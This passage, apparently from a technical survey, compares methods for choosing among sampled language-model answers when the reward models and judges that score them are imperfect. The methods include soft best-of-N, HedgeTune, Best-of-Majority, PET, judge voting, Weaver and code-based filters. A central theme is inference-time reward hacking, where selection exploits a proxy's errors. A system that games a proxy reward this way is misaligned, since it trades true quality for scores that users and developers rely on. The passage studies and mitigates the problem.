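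With many samples, this is the KL penalty from the previous section. In that section's example of 100 answers (70 wrong, 29 correct and one wrong but overrated), even the best γ gave only a 54% chance of selecting a correct answer.

Ranks work much better than raw scores in this example. If each answer's score is its rank divided by 100, with ties broken at random, the outlier gets 1.00 and the best correct answer gets 0.99. This removes the outlier's large lead, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 86% with γ at about 11.7.

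Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, also use rank-like scores between 0 and 1 to study when softening helps. They measure the reward model's error by

E(γ) = (1/γ) × log(average of exp(γ × squared error)).

At small γ, this is close to the mean squared error. As γ grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer. With unlimited samples, the shortfall of soft best-of-N from the best achievable true reward is at most

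√E(γ) × (√C₁ + √C₂) + log(C₂)/γ.

Here 1/C₁ is the base model's probability of giving an answer with the highest proxy reward, and 1/C₂ is its probability of giving one with the highest true reward. Setting γ to infinity gives the bound for ordinary best-of-N. The second term then disappears, but the first depends on the single worst error.

Suppose C₁ and C₂ are both 10, and the reward model is off by 0.1 on one answer in a thousand and almost exactly right on the rest. The bound is 0.63 for best-of-N but only 0.05 for soft best-of-N with γ = 150. With a perfect reward model, the bound falls to zero for best-of-N but only to 0.015 for soft best-of-N. Softening is therefore most useful when large errors are rare, and it makes the bound slightly worse when there are no errors. These are worst-case bounds, so the two rules may differ less in practice.

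Aminian and colleagues also tested the small model Olmo-2 1B on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With the weak reward model Beaver, best-of-N answers became less harmless at large N, and softening reduced the decline. But both effects were small, since the average harmlessness score stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stronger reward model ArmoRM, the average score rose above 0.8.

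### Tuning the strength on labelled answers

HedgeTune, introduced by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, chooses γ from a set of answers that have both proxy and true rewards. The true rewards could come from a model too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the γ at which, among the answers that the soft rule returns,

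covariance(rank, true reward) = 0.

Raising γ moves probability from lower-ranked to higher-ranked answers. This improves the true reward as long as the higher-ranked answers are better on average. The covariance reaches zero when they stop being better. HedgeTune can also choose N for ordinary best-of-N with a similar calculation.

The search relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose answers are correct only if their rank is between 0.6 and 0.9 or above 0.999. Best-of-N is then right 30% of the time with one sample, 53% with four, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve has two turning points. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if the true reward rises with rank up to some point and only falls after that. Without such a condition,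 the search could stop at the wrong turning point, so developers should plot the whole curve.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best γ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with the same number of samples.

They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which supplied the true reward. When the true reward under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, the tuned soft rule reached the peak and avoided the fall. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well, so the soft rule's advantage is that a developer can safely keep N large. When a proxy was misleading at every selection strength, the best γ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

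Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting instead of two. It samples n answers, where n is one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, and returns the answer with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average rank. Because it always picks the top score, μ needs tuning just as N does.

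### Soft selection in robot control

Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection in their robot-control experiment, where a simulator with deliberate errors scores 75 candidate movements at a time. They tried four values of γ on 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The table compares best-of-N with the soft setting they highlight for each error. An attempt counts as safe and complete if the robot finishes the task without breaking a safety rule.

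| Error in the simulator | Safe and complete, best-of-N | Safe and complete, soft | Safety violations, best-of-N | Safety violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (γ = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (γ = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Random errors in object positions (γ = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. Soft selection roughly doubled best-of-N's gain in safe completion for the first two errors but hardly helped with the third. No single γ was best on both measures for every error.

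Even these modest gains are uncertain. With 600 attempts per method, a difference of four points could be chance, and the highlighted settings were chosen using the same attempts that measure the gain. The first two soft results are also higher than the 49.8% that best-of-N achieved with an error-free simulator. This may be due to luck or because even that simulator looks only a few steps ahead.

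Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights that the verifier gives to safety and task progress, though reweighting can't reveal a danger that the simulator fails to predict. On held-out tasks, refitting helped slightly when the simulated arm responded too strongly, but it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm responded too weakly.

### Adjusting caution to the shape of the scores

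The best amount of caution may differ between prompts. Best-of-Tails, the rule that Hsu and colleagues propose, estimates it from the top scores for each prompt:

1. Draw N answers and scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top √N scores and measure how far each falls short of 1.
3. Estimate κ, the average of log(g/shortfall) over these scores, where g is the shortfall of the next score down.
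4. Set m = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, such as the median across prompts.
5. Return an answer at random, with probability proportional to (1 + (m − 1) × γ × score)^(1/(m − 1)).

The weights grow exponentially with the score when m is close to 1, as in soft best-of-N, and linearly when m is 2, which is more cautious.

The estimate κ describes how common scores near the maximum are. The share of answers scoring within 0.1 of the maximum is about 0.01% if κ = 0.25, 10% if κ = 1 and 56% if κ = 4. Hsu and colleagues call the last case heavy-tailed, although elsewhere the term usually means that a few values are extremely large. They argue that strong selection is needed to find high scores when they are rare, but that when they are common, stronger selection gains little proxy reward and mostly amplifies errors.

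In the comparison from the previous section, Hsu and colleagues report that Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy than their version of pessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. On AlpacaFarm, the estimates of κ varied widely between prompts, which supports adjusting the rule for each prompt.

The scores alone can't show whether the highest ones are deserved, however. Best-of-Tails would treat the two look-alike verifiers from the earlier example identically.

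The weights can also favor high scores too weakly. Suppose the outlier in the example with 100 answers scores 0.99, since a score of exactly 1 would make κ infinite. Then κ is 0.34, and m is 1.77 with κ₀ = 0.1, the value used on AlpacaFarm. Even at the largest γ, the rule returns a correct answer only 38% of the time, compared with 29% for a random pick. Most of the remaining probability goes to the 70 low-scoring answers, because the formula has no threshold to exclude them.

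Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy below about 50 samples and unreliable when the scores form several clusters. Clusters are likely on problems with right or wrong answers if the reward model separates correct answers from incorrect ones well.

### Keeping only frequent answers

Best-of-Majority, from Di and colleagues, combines voting with ranking. It groups the samples by final answer, discards any answer whose share is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. In the experiments, each answer's reward was the average score of the solutions that led to it.

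Frequent answers are safer because the error bound from the previous section, √(C′ε²), is smaller for them. For an answer that makes up a share q of the base model's output, C′ is 1/q, so the error is at most ε/√q. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 for an answer that appears in 0.5% of samples. For an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples, the bound is 1, which is the whole reward scale.

In the example with 100 answers, any threshold between 1% and 29% removes the outlier, as long as no other solution reaches its final answer. If all the correct solutions agree, Best-of-Majority then always returns the correct answer, while pessimistic rejection sampling does so at most 92% of the time.

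Di and colleagues tested the rule on AIME competition problems, with Qwen3-4B writing the solutions and AceMath-7B-RM scoring them. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, best-of-N's accuracy tended to fall, and majority voting's stayed low. Best-of-Majority beat both from 200 samples upwards, and its accuracy didn't fall noticeably. At 2,000 samples, its 0.5% threshold removed final answers that appeared fewer than about ten times. With a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K, however, best-of-N did as well as Best-of-Majority.

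This rule can fail when a model's samples lack diversity. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 samples give the same wrong answer and five give the correct one. The wrong answer passes any frequency filter, so the rule always returns it if the reward model also scores it higher. If the correct answer scores higher, the outcome depends on the threshold. At 2% the rule always returns the correct answer, but at 10% it discards that answer and always returns the wrong one. In theory, the threshold should be three quarters of the base model's probability of giving the best answer, but a developer doesn't know that probability.

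Averaging each answer's scores does protect against one danger of low diversity, which is that a repeated wrong answer gets many chances at a lucky high score. Suppose the 95 wrong solutions score 0.5 on average and the five correct ones 0.6, and differences in wording add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A correct solution then has the highest single score only 33% of the time, but the correct answer has the higher average 99% of the time.

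The rule works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

It is also possible to keep best-of-N and change the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. Starting from an ordinary reward model, PET repeatedly runs best-of-N and adjusts the model to reduce

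(average score of the selected answers − average score of reference answers) + β × (error on the preference data).

The first part lowers the scores of whatever best-of-N currently selects. The second part, weighted by β, keeps the model consistent with the original comparisons between answers. An answer can therefore keep a high score only if the comparisons support it.

Xu and colleagues tested PET with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the selected output to one written by a person. The paper's introduction and a later table show that these results are for summaries of Reddit posts, although the original caption names IMDB, a collection of film reviews.

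| Reward model | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| After PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

PET did better at every N, but its lead shrank from about ten points to under three. The ordinary reward model showed no decline in this range, so the test can't show whether PET prevents one. PET may just have produced a better reward model.

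Stronger evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which can push a model much further towards high scores. Without a KL penalty, the judge preferred summaries from the model trained against the ordinary reward model only 7.2% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the one trained against the PET model. But with a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model did slightly better than the PET model, at 40.2% compared with 36.0%.

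### Choosing between the rules

None of these studies compares all five methods on the same answers and reward models, so the choice of method depends mainly on what information is available and which errors are likely.

| Method | Information needed | Error it addresses | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | The reward model's internal features and typical answers from the base model | High scores for unusual answers | Favours typical answers even when they are wrong |
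| Soft best-of-N | A strength setting, which HedgeTune chooses from labelled answers | Occasional overrated top scores | No one strength suits every kind of error |
| Best-of-Tails | At least 50 or so scores per prompt, a strength setting and a typical κ | Overly strong selection when many scores are near the maximum | Can't tell deserved high scores from undeserved ones |
| Best-of-Majority | Final answers that a program can match, and a frequency threshold | Rare overrated answers and lucky wording | Keeps repeated wrong answers and may discard rare correct ones |
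| PET | Preference data and further training of the reward model | Overrated answers that best-of-N finds during training | Showed no clear gain from more samples between 16 and 128 |

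## Can better or repeated verification raise the ceiling?

A better verifier can raise the precision ceiling a lot, because the ceiling depends heavily on how often wrong answers pass. Repeating the same kind of check usually helps much less, since a wrong answer that passes a judge once tends to pass it again, and to pass other judges too. The most helpful extra checks, such as running a calculation as code, fail for different reasons than the original check.

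### What a lower false-positive rate buys

The table shows the ceiling for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers, on an easier and a harder problem.

| False-positive rate | Ceiling, solve rate 30% | Ceiling, solve rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 8% |
| 1% | 97% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% |

A verifier that accepted every correct answer instead of 90% of them would raise the two ceilings only slightly by comparison, to 81% and 9% with a false-positive rate of 10%.

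In principle, a second check could provide the tenfold improvement in the first step. Suppose an answer must pass two checks, each with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, 81% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones pass both, and the ceilings become 97% and 45%. If the second check always repeats the first verdict, the ceilings stay the same. Real verifiers fall between these two cases.

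### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean has a false-positive rate close to zero and accepts any complete formal proof, apart from practical limits such as time-outs, so accuracy roughly matches coverage. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts, a thousand attempts almost always include a correct proof, and the checker identifies it. With the 10% verifier above, the system would be right only 8% of the time.

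This holds only if the formal statement expresses the intended problem. A misstatement is worse than an ordinary false positive in one way, because it affects every attempt. If it makes the theorem easier, more attempts only raise the chance that the system returns a valid proof of the wrong theorem. If 3% of a benchmark's statements are wrong in this way, accuracy on the intended problems can't exceed 97%, however many proofs the model writes. But a person has to review each statement only once for all the attempts.

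The larger obstacle is that most tasks have no formal version. Even in mathematics, formalising research proofs still takes a lot of work, as Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Where formal verification isn't available, systems have to rely on judges and reward models.

### Why more judges may not help

Iyengar models repeated judging by giving each answer its own probability of being accepted on each call. A majority vote over many calls then accepts nearly every answer whose probability is above one half and rejects nearly every answer whose probability is below it. This removes random errors, but if the judge is wrong about an answer on most calls, the vote will almost always be wrong about it too.

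Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one call accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k calls accepts, with k odd. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

that is, when it inflates the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Suppose 40% of answers are correct, and judges always accept 90% of these and always reject the other 10%. Among the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and pass 75% of calls, while the rest pass 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a majority vote over many calls accepts all the persuasive ones, which are 60%. The vote accepts the same 90% of correct answers as a single call, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct answer instead passes 60% of calls, the vote accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though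 more wrong answers pass.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge. The questions came from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
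| Average ceiling | 72%, unchanged | 57% to 64% |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points (N = 4) to +4.8 points (N = 64) |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, so a majority vote was unlikely to remove them. Voting could still have helped by accepting more correct answers. If the calls had been independent, a majority vote over nine calls would have accepted almost every correct answer, raising the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate from 1.84 to 1.93. The ratio instead fell to 1.79 because the judges also agreed in rejecting some correct answers.

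Votes also use computation that could generate more samples. When Iyengar counted a judge call and a new answer equally against the budget, always using nine calls was never the best plan. Compared with the best division of the budget, it lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, while always using one call lost only 0.1 points on MATH-500 but 2.6 on GPQA.

A developer can't work out the benefit from the judges' average error rates alone. The gain predicted from those averages on GPQA at N = 64 was 10 points, about twice the actual gain, because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. The gain predicted from each answer's acceptance rate, measured in a pilot, was 4.6 points.

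### Weighting many weak verifiers

A plain vote gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Weaver, a method introduced by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, instead weights each verifier by its estimated accuracy. It needs correctness labels for only about 1% of the questions. The main version combines 33 open reward models and judges, most of them far from perfect:

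1. Rescale each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then turn them into accept or reject votes, using the labelled questions to set the threshold.
2. Drop verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing, unless the share of correct answers makes that plausible.
3. Estimate the true- and false-positive rates of the remaining verifiers from how often they agree.
4. Combine the votes into a probability that each answer is correct, and return the answer with the highest.

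The third step is possible without labels for every answer because accurate verifiers tend to agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, the share of answers that both accept exceeds the product of their separate acceptance rates by

p(1 − p)(t₁ − f₁)(t₂ − f₂),

where p is the share of correct answers, estimated from the labelled questions. With three or more verifiers, there are enough such equations to find every t and f, provided that most verifiers do better than chance. Weaver fits them all at once.

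The fourth step uses the same odds rule as the precision ceiling, and each rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − t)/(1 − f). An acceptance from the 90%/10% verifier multiplies the odds by 9, while one from a 60%/40% verifier multiplies them by only 1.5. Acceptances from five of the weaker verifiers together multiply the odds by about 7.6, which is still less than a single acceptance from the stronger one.

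Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA questions, and the two MMLU sets are multiple-choice exams.

| Selection by | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
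| Top-ranked single reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier (coverage) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The gains are about 15 points over both majority voting and the single reward model. The plain average did worse than the single model, so the weighting and filtering matter more than the number of verifiers.

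Accuracy is sensitive to which verifiers are dropped, and the best rule differs between benchmarks. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, accuracy ranged from 52.0% with no verifiers dropped to 72.7% with both those that mostly accept and those that mostly reject dropped. On MATH-500, the best rule was to drop only the verifiers that mostly reject, and dropping those that mostly accept lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.4%.

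The assumption that judges err independently is another weakness. If two judges share a blind spot, they agree more often than their accuracy would predict, and the equations count that agreement as evidence that both are accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also struggled on a very hard competition set where few answers were correct, as the ceiling formula would predict.

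Iyengar's results with Weaver's released scores vary much more between benchmarks. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it gave only about 43%, less than a single judge call (46% to 49%). The 72.1% in the table comes from a different selection of GPQA questions and a newer Llama model, so the two results don't strictly contradict. But a gap of nearly 30 points is a good reason to test a combined score on the intended task before relying on it.

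Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a small fraction of the compute.

### Using code to check calculations

Small models are unreliable at checking arithmetic. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, asked Llama models to verify sums of three-digit numbers. The accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model fell sharply as the sums got longer, but letting it write and run code removed most of the drop.

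T1 turns this into a filter. The model rewrites the calculations in a solution as a short program, runs it, and rejects the solution if the results don't match. A reward model then scores the remaining solutions, and T1 selects the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score. Kang and colleagues trained the small models for both stages on the outputs of larger ones.

With this method and 64 samples, Llama-3.2 1B did better on MATH-500 than Llama-3.1 8B did with a single answer. A 1-billion-parameter judge with the filter also outperformed an 8-billion-parameter judge without it. The filter's program added about 600 tokens per solution, far fewer than the roughly 4,400 in the larger judge's written reasoning.

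The filter helps because a calculator and a reward model make different mistakes. Suppose the filter passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, which is a weak check by itself. If its errors are independent of the 90%/10% verifier's, adding it raises the ceiling from 79% to 92% on a problem with a 30% solve rate.

Kang and colleagues also prove that accuracy rises when a filter removes more wrong answers, assuming it still accepts correct answers at the same rate. In practice, the filter can reject a correct solution, which no later step can recover. Adding the filter lowered accuracy on geometry and on the hardest MATH-500 problems.

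### Checking one proposed error at a time

Long proofs in ordinary language are hard to check with a program. Nie and colleagues studied how well language models can filter such proofs before a human expert reads them. Correct proofs of hard problems are rare, so the researchers fixed the share of valid proofs that the filter could reject and measured how many invalid ones it caught.

Asking for more verdicts on the whole proof soon stopped helping. The filter could reject at most 5% of valid proofs, and the judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Going from 16 verdicts to 64 changed the share of invalid proofs caught from 41.4% to 39.7% on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. On research-level problems, the share stayed at 35.6%. More verdicts give a more precise estimate of how likely the judge is to reject a proof, but they don't make the judge better at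 finding errors.

In their method, OSVerify, a proposer divides the proof into parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole. A validator then checks each proposed error 16 times, deciding each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the largest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives, and the filter rejects proofs whose score is above a threshold.

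| Invalid proofs caught | Voting on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one candidate proof in ten is valid, the Putnam figures correspond to precision ceilings of about 15%, 26% and 50%. An expert would still read many invalid proofs, but far fewer per valid one.

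Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and the best settings for that amount, whole-proof voting caught 41.4% of invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 86.2%. The test sets are small, though, with only 58 invalid Putnam solutions, and Nie and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation. When they set the Putnam threshold on separate valid proofs, OSVerify caught 77.6% of invalid solutions and rejected 4% of valid ones, while voting caught no invalid solutions.

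They also applied the method, with stronger models, to 11 OpenAI preprints in mathematics. It found errors in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. It found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

### Models choosing among their own answers

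Using the model that wrote the answers as the verifier requires the fewest extra resources. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) drew eight answers per question from each of several Qwen2.5 models and asked each model to pick the best of its own answers. The baseline was a majority vote over the same eight answers, so only the selection step differed.

| Model size | GSM8K, model picks | GSM8K, majority vote | MATH-500, model picks | MATH-500, majority vote |
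|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The two smaller models lost 5 to 17 points by choosing for themselves. The smallest picked the first answer in the list about three quarters of the time, so part of its loss comes from the order of the answers. With 150 questions per benchmark, the remaining gap at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance.

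The gap closed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When its choice differed from the majority answer and exactly one of the two was right, the model was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages are rough because there were 8 disagreements in total on GSM8K and 24 on MATH-500.

Mirzaei tested no larger models, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues included a self-verification method among their baselines for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It scored below majority voting on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500, for example, it scored 78.1%, compared with 83.0% for majority voting. Both studies used models that didn't write long chains of reasoning before answering, so newer reasoning models may judge their own work better.

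### When a strict threshold pays for software agents

A software agent often gets only a few attempts at a problem, so rejecting a correct answer does more harm. Iyengar studied this with a 32-billion-parameter agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using a language-model judge to estimate the probability that each patch was correct.

The drop described earlier, from 32.5% to 25.1% with one attempt and a threshold of 0.5, means the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

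A stricter threshold raises precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct, but lowers the chance that any patch passes. With one attempt, accuracy is the share of patches that are both correct and accepted, so filtering can lower it but not raise it. When there are many attempts, at least one patch almost always passes, so accuracy depends mainly on precision.

The table illustrates this for issues that are all equally hard. The strict threshold accepts 77% of correct patches, as in Iyengar's data, and an assumed 35% of wrong ones. The lenient threshold accepts 95% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, both assumed figures.

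| Attempts | No judge | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 39.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 43.3% | 51.5% |

SPLIT's choices from pilot data follow the same order, from no judge to a strict threshold.

Submitting the patch with the highest score avoids the problem at small N, because the system always submits something. This method matched submitting without a judge at one attempt, beat every fixed threshold from two attempts on, and led the best threshold by 4.4 points at 16 attempts. The data stop at 16, so they don't show whether this judge's highest scores would remain reliable with hundreds of attempts.

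If a wrong patch does more harm than no patch, a strict threshold can be worthwhile even with one attempt. At the rates in the table, it is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong patch is more than about a sixth of the benefit from a correct one.
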